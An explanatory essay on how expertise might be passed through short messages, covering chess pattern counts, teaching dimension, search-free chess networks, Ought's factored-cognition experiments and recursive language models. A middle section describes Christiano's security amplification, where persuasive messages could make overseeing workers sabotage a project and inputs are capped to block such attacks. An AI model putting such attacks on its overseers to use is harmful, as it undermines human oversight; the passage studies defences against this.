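Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested whether players store only the relations between pieces by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Swapping left and right keeps all the attacks and defences but moves the pieces to unusual squares. Masters' recall fell from 77% to 63%, when it should not have changed if they stored only relations. Averaged over all the players, the loss was about 10 percentage points, close to the 11 points lost by a program whose patterns were all tied to particular squares.

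The evidence that people store separate patterns for White and Black is weaker. When Gobet and Simon reflected positions from top to bottom, so that White's arrangements became Black's, they found no reliable drop in people's recall. Their program stored the two colours separately, yet its recall fell by only two points, so the experiment can't show whether people also store them separately. If people use one pattern for both colours, 25,000 patterns could replace 50,000.

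A newer program, CHREST, gave a much higher figure. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon built versions with 500, 10,000 and 300,000 patterns. They set these sizes so that the program's recall after five seconds would roughly match that of strong amateurs, experts and masters, and they say they have no strong independent evidence of how many patterns masters hold. Even the largest version recalled about eight percentage points less than the masters did.

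These estimates differ so much partly because recall is a poor measure of a library's size. In CHREST, going from 10,000 patterns to 300,000 raised recall after a one-second look from 44% to 55%, or about two points for each doubling. A small error in the score, or a small change to the program, can therefore change the estimate severalfold. The programs also count differently. CHREST can keep only three patterns in short-term memory, while the original theory allowed about seven, so it probably needs larger patterns to recall as much. Its total can also include patterns of a single piece.

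### Templates or search

Unlike MAPP, CHREST can also develop patterns that come up often into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for details that vary. One template it learned has a core of 13 pieces, with slots for details such as the squares of the white king and a white rook. Filling a slot takes the program a quarter of a second, while learning a new pattern takes about eight seconds. When Gobet and Simon switched the slots off, the largest version's recall after ten seconds fell from 84% to 64.5%. They expect a master to have several thousand templates, each of which may take hours to learn.

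Holding doubted that any store of patterns could explain most of chess skill. He thought strong players are better at searching ahead and judging the positions they reach. In a 1982 experiment, he and Reynolds showed players random positions. The stronger players remembered the positions no better than the weaker players did, but they found better moves after thinking about them.

Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that players recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board. A memory test on the board position would miss most of this recognition. They also cite a study by Saariluoma in which players tended to choose a familiar checkmate even when a shorter but unusual one was available, as one would expect if they relied on patterns. But they concede that the original theory underestimated the size of chunks and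 the speed of long-term storage, and that stronger players search slightly deeper.

This reply defends pattern recognition persuasively, but it makes the two explanations hard to separate, because every step of a search now involves recognition. The recall experiments can't settle the matter either, because they measure how well people put chess pieces back, not how well they choose moves.

### A small answer to a large question

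The dispute over numbers matters much less for the length of a message than for the size of the library. One bit settles one yes-or-no choice, so naming one of N things takes log₂N bits, rounded up. For a library of 50,000 patterns,

log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6

so 16 bits are enough. Holding's 2,500 patterns would need 12 bits and CHREST's 300,000 would need 19. A move is shorter still. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, list 1,968 moves that a piece could ever make from one square to another, and naming one of these takes 11 bits.

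Describing the position takes far more. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, explains how he estimated the number of positions that could occur in a legal game. He first constructed a set of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions that includes every legal one. He and others then checked a random sample of two million and estimated that about 5.5% of the set was legal. This gives about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and

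log₂(4.82 × 10⁴⁴) ≈ 148.4

so specifying an arbitrary one takes 149 bits. A 20-bit message has room for the name of a pattern or the best move, but not for the position that the move answers. Someone limited to messages of that size could receive a master's advice but could not tell the master what they needed advice about.

The 149 bits can encode any legal position, but most legal positions look nothing like those in real games. Ruoss and colleagues' training data contain about 530 million different positions from online games. If the sender and the receiver both have that list, 29 bits are enough to name any position on it.

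A master can also shorten the description by naming chunks. Masters in Gobet and Simon's experiment usually recalled a position in three or four chunks. Four 16-bit names take 64 bits, plus whatever is needed to fill a template's slots. The names don't need extra information about squares, because each chunk already includes its location. Chase and Simon had suggested that short-term memory works in much this way, holding labels for patterns stored in long-term memory.

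But a 16-bit name identifies a pattern only to a receiver who has the same library and numbers it the same way. Two masters who learned from different games will not have identical patterns, let alone have numbered them in the same order.

### Holding the library and finding the entry

Suppose someone wrote out a master's library of 50,000 patterns for a worker who did not have it, using 20 words per entry to describe the pattern, what to do about it and perhaps an exception. An adult reading at 240 words a minute would get through 3,600 words, or 180 entries, in fifteen minutes. That is about one entry in 280.

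A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the amount of text it can process at once. By 2025, several commercial models had windows of a million tokens, enough to hold about 33,000 entries of 30 tokens each.

| Number of patterns | Source of the estimate | Bits to name one | Time for a person to read all | Tokens for a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
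| 2,500 | Holding | 12 | 3.5 hours | 75,000 |
| 10,000 | Simon and Gilmartin, low end | 14 | 14 hours | 300,000 |
| 50,000 | The figure usually quoted | 16 | 69 hours | 1.5 million |
| 100,000 | Simon and Gilmartin, high end | 17 | 139 hours | 3 million |
| 300,000 | Gobet and Simon | 19 | 417 hours | 9 million |

A person with fifteen minutes can't read even the smallest of these libraries. A model with a million-token window could hold the two smallest in full, but not the three largest. The figures of 20 words and 30 tokens per entry are assumptions, and entries in medicine or law would need to be longer. Some skills need fewer entries. For example, the album of rare chick types that Biederman and Shiffrar proposed would presumably be much smaller than a chess master's library.

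Reading the entries is also not the same as learning them. At CHREST's rate of eight seconds per pattern, a person would need about 111 hours to learn 50,000 patterns and could learn about 110 in fifteen minutes. Yet Gobet and Simon say reaching a professional level takes nearly a decade of training. Templates may account for some of the difference, since learning 3,000 of them at an hour each would take 3,000 hours. Players also have to encounter the patterns and learn which moves go with them.

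Storage is hardly a problem for a computer. Chess has 12 kinds of piece, counting the two colours separately, and 64 squares, so recording one piece on one square takes 10 bits. Fifty thousand patterns of five pieces, each with a suggested move, would fit in less than half a megabyte. A worker could keep these patterns on a disk and look up one at a time when needed.

The harder part is knowing which entry to look up. CHREST finds a pattern through a branching series of tests, each of which checks what is on the next square. If every test were a yes-or-no question that ruled out half of the remaining entries, 16 would be enough to find one entry among 50,000. Short-lived workers could even take one question each, as long as each could see the position or get the answer from someone who could.

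This works for chess because the index uses features that anyone can see, such as a white pawn on f2. Without such features, even a tiny library can be hard to search, as it was for the students who overlooked the fortress story. An index for that kind of knowledge has to use goals and obstacles, which a beginner may not be able to identify.

### The fewest examples that identify a rule

So far the calculation has treated expertise as a list of separate patterns. If a rule connects the patterns, a teacher may be able to convey them with far fewer examples. The computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied this possibility in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), using a measure called the teaching dimension.

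Suppose that the learner already has a set of candidate rules, C, and knows that one of them is correct. The teacher picks some cases and labels each one correctly as "yes" or "no". The examples teach rule c if c fits all of them and no other rule in C does. If T(c) is the smallest number of examples that can do this, the teaching dimension of the whole set is

TD(C) = the largest T(c) for any rule c in C

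It therefore describes the rule that is hardest to teach, with the best possible choice of examples.

Suppose a rule labels whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 "yes" if they are at or above a threshold and "no" otherwise. If the threshold is 638, the teacher can say that 637 is "no" and 638 is "yes". No other threshold fits both examples, so two are enough.

A learner who chose which numbers to ask about could halve the remaining range each time and would need about ten questions, while one who saw numbers at random would need 1,500 draws on average to see both 637 and 638. A good teacher can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

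A different set of rules removes this advantage. Suppose that at most one of the 1,000 numbers is a "yes". If 638 is the "yes", one example is enough to teach the rule. But if there is no "yes", the teacher has to show all 1,000 numbers, because any number left out might be the "yes". The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000. If the learner knew that there was exactly one "yes", it would fall to 1.

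A library of unrelated patterns is just as hard to teach. If each of 50,000 patterns could be good or bad regardless of the others, the teacher would need 50,000 examples, however carefully they chose them. Real chess patterns are related, so the number of examples needed to teach a master's knowledge probably lies between 50,000 and the number needed for the threshold, but nobody has worked out where.

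All these results depend on the learner already considering the right possible rules. The examples 637 and 638 identify the rule only for someone who knows it is a threshold. If the "yes" numbers might also have an upper limit, the teacher may need two more examples to mark it. Someone who thinks the rule might be about even numbers will need still other examples.

Polanyi's pupil faces the same difficulty with the beech tree. Biederman and Shiffrar's chick-sexing sheet may also have worked so well because its readers had the right candidates, since they could already tell a round shape from a pointed one. A teacher writing to a stranger has to guess which candidates the reader has in mind, and a pair of examples that works well for one reader may mislead another.

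### When examples are shorter than the rule

Counting examples can be misleading, because one example might be a single number and another a whole chess game. In *The teaching size* (2019), Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri proposed adding up the length of the examples instead and finding the shortest total that identifies the rule.

Two examples are enough to convey the threshold rule, but stating the rule takes fewer bits. Naming one number out of 1,000 takes 10 bits, so "the threshold is 638" takes 10 bits if the receiver knows what kind of rule to expect. Two numbers with their labels take 22 bits.

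Examples can be shorter than instructions when the rule is awkward to state. Suppose a teacher wants a learner to write words backwards and sends the example abc → cba. That example also fits two other rules, swapping the first and last letters and sorting the letters in reverse alphabetical order. The example bcad → dacb rules out both. It contains eight letters, while the instruction "write the letters in reverse order" contains 29.

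Even this example also fits other rules, such as a code that replaces b with d and c with a. Telle and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the learner tries possible programs roughly from shortest to longest and accepts the first one that fits. The teacher, who knows this, only needs to rule out the programs that the learner would try before the right one. In their experiments with a very simple programming language, the examples were usually shorter than the program they identified.

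That is a good reason to expect examples to be useful in short messages. But they shorten the message by leaving the learner the extra work of going through the possible programs. People also don't consider rules in a fixed order that a teacher can look up. A bounded worker might have time to read a short message but not to work out what it means.

### Chess without search

A neural network can hold something like a master's library in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ruoss and colleagues tested how far this could go by training a network to play chess without searching ahead. They took positions from ten million online games and had Stockfish, a very strong program that does search, score every legal move in each position. The resulting 15.3 billion scores would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute.

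They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. To play, the program has the network score each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without exploring the opponent's possible replies. In fast online games against people it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles.

The network could not have done this by memorising answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Its weights are also too small to hold all the scores. Each score falls into one of 128 bands and so takes 7 bits, and a plain list of them would fill about 13 gigabytes even without the positions. The weights take up about one gigabyte if each is stored in four bytes. The network must have learned regularities that it uses to produce scores for new positions.

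In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a version of their program that runs its network of about 240 million weights only once per position and plays the move the network ranks highest. It reached a rating of 2347, compared with 2299 on the same scale for Ruoss's largest network, and used about a thirtieth of the computation.

In one game, an earlier network by Monroe and Chalmers, used with search, reached a losing position and built a fortress, a defence that the opponent cannot break through. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the fortress as lost. The newer network rated a draw as by far the most likely result and gave 93% of its preference to the only move that held the draw. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to show what their network does well, so it doesn't mean the network usually evaluates positions better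 than Stockfish.

"Without search" means that these programs do no explicit search, but their networks may still look ahead internally. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found signs that an earlier network of this kind represents moves some way into the future.

Adding explicit search still makes a program much stronger. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela Chess Zero was rated 2418 when it used only its network's evaluations of positions, and 2858 when it also searched. A 440-point rating lead corresponds to an expected score of about 93%. This is a cleaner test than the experiments on people, because the network stays the same while the search is turned on or off. For programs, at least, Holding and his critics were both partly right.

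A bounded worker whose expertise is in its weights needs no time to read the written library and no index to find the right entry. A model instance keeps that expertise even if it remembers nothing of its earlier tasks. The drawback is the amount of training, which in Ruoss's case took about 300,000 scored moves for each of the 50,000 patterns usually credited to a master.

The worker still has to receive the whole position. In another example from Monroe and Chalmers, Black's best move traps a white rook, but only because a white pawn stands on b2. With the pawn there, the network gives the trapping move its highest weight, 37%. Without the pawn, that weight falls below 5% and a different move ranks first. If a message described every piece except that pawn, a worker running the same network would choose the wrong move.

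## Sending examples through limited messages and pointers

A sender who describes a chess position may leave out the one pawn that matters. A pointer to the whole position avoids this because the receiver can open it and look. Ought built pointers into its design because without them workers could ask only questions short enough to write out in full. For example, a worker who wanted to ask why the hero of a novel crashed the car would have to include the full text of the novel in the question.

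### Passing on a book unread

In Ought's system, a message is text that can include pointers, which are references to other messages. Suppose a doctor wants to find which of 1,024 past skin cases is most like a new patient's. The doctor writes "Which case in L is most like N?", where L points to the library of past cases and N to the patient's file. The worker who gets this question sees one short sentence. Without opening either pointer, the worker can ask for pointers to the two halves of L, then send the same question about each half to a different colleague. Those colleagues split their halves in turn, and after ten rounds each pointer leads to a single case. Other workers then compare the cases in pairs and send back a pointer to the closer one, until the first worker receives a pointer to the closest case overall.

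Only the workers who compare two cases need to read them. The rest follow a procedure that would be the same for court decisions or chess positions. A pointer of a few characters therefore gives everyone access to the library, but no one learns dermatology from it, so the workers who compare cases still have to know what makes two rashes alike.

Steps that ignore what is behind a pointer are easy to reuse. Ought later built a prototype called Affable, which stored people's steps and repeated them when the same situation came up. Ought reports that the engineer Derek Elkins asked Affable to evaluate two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and supplied the steps by hand, after which Affable could evaluate all later expressions without human help. Two examples were presumably enough because the steps depended only on the form of an expression. A judgement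 that two rashes look alike depends on the rashes themselves, so storing it helps only if the same pair comes up again.

### How much one worker may read

Researchers distinguish two versions of the scheme by how much each worker may take in. In high-bandwidth oversight, the worker is a person with somewhere between 15 minutes and a day, who can accept any request in ordinary language and read as much of the material as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, a worker may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this applies to answers from colleagues as well as to the original question. Anything larger has to stay behind an unopened pointer. (Both versions are called oversight because the worker's judgements guide the training of an AI system.)

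The stricter version exists for security. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher behind amplification, defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. A worker who goes wrong at random one day in a million is not much of a threat, because the others can correct the mistake. But if ten copies of a worker read the same persuasive argument, all ten go wrong together. Christiano therefore wants to split questions until no worker reads anything complicated enough to contain an attack.

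He measures how complicated a question Q is by

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the chance that someone who makes up questions at random, using a mixture of sensible strategies, would produce Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of ten bits.

Researchers could test simple questions for attacks. Christiano calculates that someone who produces one question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would produce two million. A deliberate search for harmful questions might find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. He concludes that testing 100 million (10⁸) random questions is feasible. He would feel fairly safe relying on that many to contain no attack and unsafe relying on 10³⁰, though both figures are guesses and he doesn't know where in between the attacks would start.

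A set of 10⁸ possible inputs allows about 26.6 bits per message, and a set of 10³⁰ allows about 99.7. That is very little:

| What the worker sees | Set of 10⁸ inputs | Set of 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary English, at roughly one bit per letter | about 5 words | about 18 words |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 21 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

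Naming one of the 50,000 patterns a chess master knows takes 16 bits, which would fit within the safe limit. Describing an arbitrary chess position takes 149 bits, which exceeds even the larger limit that Christiano considers unsafe.

Splitting also has to make questions simpler, and Christiano argues that it would because a sub-question carries less information about the question it came from. A worker asked "When did this event happen?" can't tell whether the person asking wants to know if the event caused the Great Depression or if it resulted from the Spanish flu. If every question produces 16 sub-questions, each must lose about five bits of information about the original question. But a learner often needs to know what an example is for to see which of its features matter, so hiding a message's purpose for security makes the example in it harder to use.

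With so few possible inputs, someone could record a person's answer to each one in a table and use the table instead of the person. Low-bandwidth workers can therefore do a task only if many uses of one fixed table could do it. Christiano accepts this, and considers it an open question whether enough copies of such an "impoverished overseer" working together could become arbitrarily capable. The table would be an enormous collection of examples of good answers, but because its entries would be fixed, any learning would have to take place in the messages between workers.

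### Reading comprehension in ninety seconds

Ought tested factored cognition on people under much looser limits. By mid-2018 it had a web app called Mosaic for building trees of questions, but had tried it only informally, with one person filling in every workspace. It then ran seven one-hour sessions over two months, each with seven to ten people from AI research organisations. In six sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Mosaic showed each person one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds.

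The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. According to Ought, a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, which was longer than a session. The 90-second limit also made people frantic, which Ought thought might be making the problems needlessly hard. Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. At one bit per letter, that is still about four times Christiano's unsafe limit.

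Ought also learned that it wanted roughly the same people to come back each time, so that they could get better at splitting questions. The workers discussed strategy in a chat and collected what worked in a shared document. This departs from the theory, because the workers could forget each passage but kept their skill at splitting questions and improved it by practising together, much as apprentices do. Nobody tested whether strangers who had only the strategy document would have done as well.

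Ought used these exploratory sessions mainly to learn how to run better ones. It tentatively described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and doubted that it had reached the hardest part. The questions didn't require a new skill, since all the participants could already read a passage and answer questions about it. This made them a much easier test than the problem halfway through a mathematics textbook.

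### Forty-one programmers and one wrong line

In a second project, Relay, Ought let people organise the work however they liked. Each player spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle, then left their notes and code for the next player. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and a working program. Between September and November 2018, about 100 programmers tried 40 problems and solved four.

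The longest chain had 41 players. Their puzzle involved counting numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The program recorded which digits had appeared, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. That line was still there when the last player finished. Finding the error was hard because a player had only ten minutes to understand both the puzzle and the code.

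One participant remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Other players found it useful to write tests for parts of the program. A Relay player could check the final answer on the website, but a wrong answer did not show which line had caused it. The wheel-builders in Derex's experiment did not need such tests, because a bad change showed up at once in the wheel's speed.

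We can't tell from Relay how much the ten-minute limit hurt, because Ought did not have comparable programmers solve the same problems alone. Ought notes that some of the players could not have solved them under any conditions. Many chains may also have stopped too early. The 281 turns averaged about 70 minutes per problem, while Ought's researchers thought a lone player would need between 20 and 90 minutes. This explanation is less plausible for the 41-player chain, which used almost seven hours.

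### Judging one step of an argument

Ought then moved from solving problems to checking other people's arguments. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, along with an argument made up of sub-claims supported by short quotations. A second expert picked quotations that might undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review then saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and the system accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

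Judges who saw the claims without any argument did no better than chance, guessing 20 out of 51 correctly. With the full arguments, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and two other reasonable methods gave 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have given 51%. A shorter form of argument, which went directly from quotations to the main claim, reached 65%, so the experiment did not show that the extra level in the full arguments helped.

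The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a character had finished college, but the second expert could not find a short quotation that showed it.

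In another review, a long paragraph described the everyday cruelties that a woman called Ruth endures until she snaps. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. That impression is easy to get from the full paragraph but not from 200 characters of quotation, which is all the judge sees, and the expert can't fix this by quoting more carefully. Ought suggested that larger trees, with more levels of sub-claims, could break such an impression down further, but did not test them.

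The results may not apply to other claims, because Ought's staff wrote these and chose ones that suited two-level arguments. Some people also judged more than one step of the same argument, so they knew more than the design intended.

### Finding the best of 1,024 examples

An argument in the film experiment had about four steps. Searching a large library takes more steps, and the right answer can be lost at each step. A search of the doctor's library of 1,024 skin cases works like a knockout tournament. A worker compares the new case with two stored ones and sends back the stored one that is more like the new case. The first round has 512 comparisons and leaves 512 cases, the second leaves 256, and after ten rounds and 1,023 comparisons one case remains.

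The best match has to win all ten of its comparisons. If workers choose correctly 95% of the time, its chance of surviving is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So even with workers who are nearly always right, the system loses the best example about four times in ten. This may not matter much if the example selected instead is almost as good, but it could matter a great deal if that example shows a different disease that looks similar.

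The obvious remedy is to give each comparison to several workers and take the majority answer. With three workers, the majority is right if at least two of them are:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993

| Workers per comparison | Majority is right | Best match survives ten rounds | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 1,023 |
| 3 | 99.3% | 93% | 3,069 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 5,115 |

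Repeating only the later rounds takes fewer judgements than repeating them all, because the later rounds involve few comparisons. If one worker handles each comparison in the first three rounds and five workers handle each one after that, the best match survives 85% of the time, with a total of 1,531 judgements.

These calculations assume that workers make their mistakes independently. If 3% of comparisons mislead everybody, no amount of repetition can raise the survival rate above 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. If most workers get a comparison wrong, a majority vote makes an error more likely. In the skin-disease experiment, students who had practised on a misleading look-alike were right only 38% of the time. A majority vote among three such students would be right only 32% of the time.

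The film experiment suggests that shared mistakes are common. The judges disagreed widely, but they also leaned the same way, giving most steps an average rating above 50% even when the claim was false. Ought had expected several judges per step to smooth out occasional errors, but relying on the average would have led the system to accept more false claims. The system did better when it gave weight to the most sceptical judges.

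### Knowledge that needs the whole picture

Some knowledge may be out of reach no matter how many workers vote. *Universality and security amplification* discusses an example from Wei Dai, a critic of the plan. A bilingual person has seen many English phrases with their French equivalents, but may be able to use what they learned only by reading a sentence and noticing which translation comes to mind. If no worker is allowed to read a whole sentence, nobody can use that knowledge. Christiano agrees but would still split the task. He expects the translations to get worse, perhaps until the workers know no French and can only recommend a dictionary.

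He answers that the system could relearn the skill from outside sources, such as texts and human experts. Workers might, for example, cut a sentence in two at every possible place, list the meanings each half could have, and ask which combinations make sense. They would also look for idioms and check unusual phrases against a database. But such workers need explicit knowledge of linguistics, which may be harder to acquire than the ability to translate. Machine translation systems learned from pairs of sentences without anyone giving them a correct theory of language. If the linguists are wrong about something, all the workers will share the mistake, so repeating the work won't expose it.

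The same difficulty affects how workers understand requests. People use a lot of knowledge they can't state when they notice that an instruction is ambiguous or guess what would really help the person who gave it. A worker who sees five words at a time may take a request literally without suspecting another meaning. The system could ask outside experts about this too, but it would again have to choose between small pieces, which leave out some of what the experts know, and large ones, which could carry the attacks the limit was meant to keep out.

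Christiano is more optimistic about images, partly because of a game inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving. Two players who can see a picture disagree about what it shows, and try to persuade a judge who can't see it. One says it's a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other objects, the first makes a simpler claim, perhaps that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at 60 degrees. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano thought an honest player could win quite easily. If so, workers might classify a picture by following such a chain of claims in reverse, from pixels up to "cat".

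Three rounds are not much evidence, and people who played a similar game had trouble with whiskers, because no single pixel shows whether a whisker is there. Players can also agree about every pixel but disagree about whether a dark patch is a nose or fur. More importantly, both players see the whole picture, so they can use all their unstated knowledge of cats to decide which claims to make. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the judge classifies an image after seeing only 4 of its 36 cells, but stronger players who see the whole image choose those cells, whereas nobody in a tree of bounded workers sees the whole picture.

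Another objection is that each worker in factored cognition presents a report and leaves before the moment when they would have had something to add. One critic compares a person's knowledge to the people in a meeting, most of whom speak up only when somebody proposes something they tried last week. A programmer may rely on the rule that Python code runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac, because other things they know will come to mind as soon as a file path appears.

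A system could partly imitate the full meeting by showing every intermediate result to many workers, each watching for one pattern. With 50,000 patterns, this means 50,000 questions per step, which might be feasible if the workers are computer programs. But each worker must see enough of the situation to recognise its pattern, so the reading limit is again an obstacle.

Defenders can reply that a task can rely on intuition and still be split up. People call a judgement intuitive when they can't explain how they reached it, but they can't observe how they arrive at 5 × 8 = 40 either. All thinking includes hidden steps, and a single worker can do such a step whole if it fits in the workspace. This seems right, but it leaves open where the steps come from. A radiologist's quick judgement took years of cases to develop, and a tree of people who each work for fifteen minutes has no obvious way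 to develop a new one like it. Hiring radiologists would give the tree their existing judgements but not a way to develop many more.

Supporters of factored cognition also reply that the experiments were too small. Few people expected a handful of volunteers to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook, and Ought always planned for software to reuse common steps and expand the trees far beyond what people could carry out. This makes the failures in Relay and Mosaic weaker evidence against factored cognition, but supporters still lack a successful human demonstration on a task that people normally need long practice to learn.

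### Language models that pass their input by reference

Language models can now do the clerical part of this at a scale Ought could not reach with people. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it into the model's context window. At first the model sees only a short description of the input, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to look at parts of the input, split it up and send the pieces to fresh model instances. Their answers go into other variables, which the first model can combine or pass on without reading. Because the code can contain loops, a few lines can call thousands of instances.

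Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, and used a smaller version of it to answer the calls. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Variable, no calls | Variable, one level of calls | Variable, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from a few of 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 (too long to fit) | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
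| Classify nearly every line and combine the results | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Compare nearly every pair of lines | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

In the first task, the variable accounts for almost all of the improvement, because the model could search the documents with code and read only the promising ones. In the other two, the answer depends on nearly every line, so keyword searches worked poorly compared with having a model read each piece. The third task most resembles comparing new cases with a library, and GPT-5 failed it almost completely when it tried to do everything in one context, even though the input easily fit.

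More levels of calls did not always help. Qwen3-Coder, which is weaker at this kind of work, scored 48 on the second task with one level and 32 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes in its code, which spread when the called models wrote code of their own.

These systems are a good test of pointers but only a partial test of bounded workers. GPT-5 can hold 272,000 tokens, and the model in charge keeps a record of its own earlier steps. The models that read the pieces had also already learned in training how to classify a line of text, so the message had to supply only the line and the question.

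*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines an arrangement closer to Ought's. When the model calls itself, the call runs in a separate context and returns only its answer to the original context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same arrangement to study how well such models perform on problems unlike those in their training. In both, the running model has only the context for the current sub-problem, much as each of Ought's participants saw only one workspace.

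The recursive system still depends on knowing how to divide the work. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of parts that depend on one another. The recursive system raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its score on the mathematics problems from 26% to 5.6% and on the computer science problems from 40.4% to 11%. When the researchers added written hints about how to split the problems, those two scores rose to 32% and 46%, and the overall score to 65.6%. In a separate test on the line-classifying task, they put a record of an earlier recursive solution in GPT-5's instructions. The model then divided the work better and got more answers right, even when the example came from an unrelated task.

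## Demonstrations and written instructions between language models

GPT-5 divided a new task better when its prompt contained a record of an earlier solution, although nobody had trained it on that record. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task from material in its prompt without any change to its weights. A new instance needs the material again, so unless someone retrains the model, one instance can pass on what it works out only in writing. That writing can contain demonstrations, which are examples of the task being done, or instructions, or both.

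### One task, two prompts

Suppose a model has to name the capital of a country. The prompt can contain three finished pairs and an unfinished one:

- Japan → Tokyo
- Chile → Santiago
- France → Paris
- Egypt →

A prompt can convey a task through examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, or through a written instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". If either prompt ends with Egypt, a capable model answers Cairo. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the two prompts also put the model into the same internal state.

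They looked at attention heads, small components that move information from earlier parts of a prompt to later ones. First they recorded each head's average output on prompts that the model answered correctly. Then they took a useless prompt, such as a list in which the capitals had been shuffled among the countries, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The head's score was

effect = P(correct answer, output replaced) − P(correct answer, output left alone)

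A head with a high score evidently carries information about which task to do. The sum of the average outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads is called a "function vector". Researchers can add this vector to the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt with no examples or instructions. In the best models, vectors taken from written instructions raised accuracy on such prompts from below 20% to above 50%.

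The two kinds of prompt relied mostly on different attention heads. They shared 7 of their top 20 heads in Llama models with 3 billion weights, and only 4 in those with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger push in the same direction.

Davidson and colleagues also combined heads found with one kind of prompt with outputs recorded with the other. This worked less well than using the same kind of prompt for both. In most comparisons, heads found with instructions carried information from demonstrations better than heads found with demonstrations carried information from instructions. They suggest that learning from examples is more basic to these models. It already works well in models trained only to predict text, whereas the instruction vectors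 became much more effective after later training to follow requests.

The models were small, the roughly 50 tasks were simple, and a common representation could exist somewhere the method did not examine. Still, the result somewhat supports the usual practice of giving models both instructions and examples, since the models seem to use them in partly different ways.

### What a demonstration supplies

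The three pairs in the capital-city prompt fit two tasks, because Tokyo, Santiago and Paris are the largest cities in their countries as well as the capitals. Cairo is also both, so a model that answers Cairo could have inferred either task. Adding Australia → Canberra rules out the largest city, much as a good teacher's examples rule out alternatives in Goldman and Kearns's account, but the word "capital" does so more easily.

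Examples are better at showing what an answer should look like. Davidson and colleagues left some classification tasks out of their comparison because a short instruction did not specify which words the model should answer with. A model asked to judge the mood of a review could answer "positive", "good" or "four stars", and one labelled review is enough to show which is wanted. A sentence about the format would work too, so this knowledge isn't deeply tacit, but people tend to forget to write it down.

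A demonstration can also supply a method that the model would not have found. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent (a model that takes actions as well as writing text) does everyday jobs such as sending emails and making payments. The agent writes code to use nine simulated apps and must look up how each one works.

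The training tasks came without solutions that could serve as demonstrations. Gupta and colleagues had a model attempt the tasks, kept the attempts that passed an automatic check, and used those as demonstrations when the model retried the tasks it had failed. This produced solutions to more than 95% of the training tasks.

Showing an agent the full solution to the most similar task raised its success rate by 29 percentage points over showing it nothing. One fixed demonstration written by a person raised it by about 13 points, presumably because it showed the form of a solution and the general routine. The 16-point difference may not be due only to the choice of task, because the demonstrations also differed in who wrote them. Solutions from larger models also helped smaller ones.

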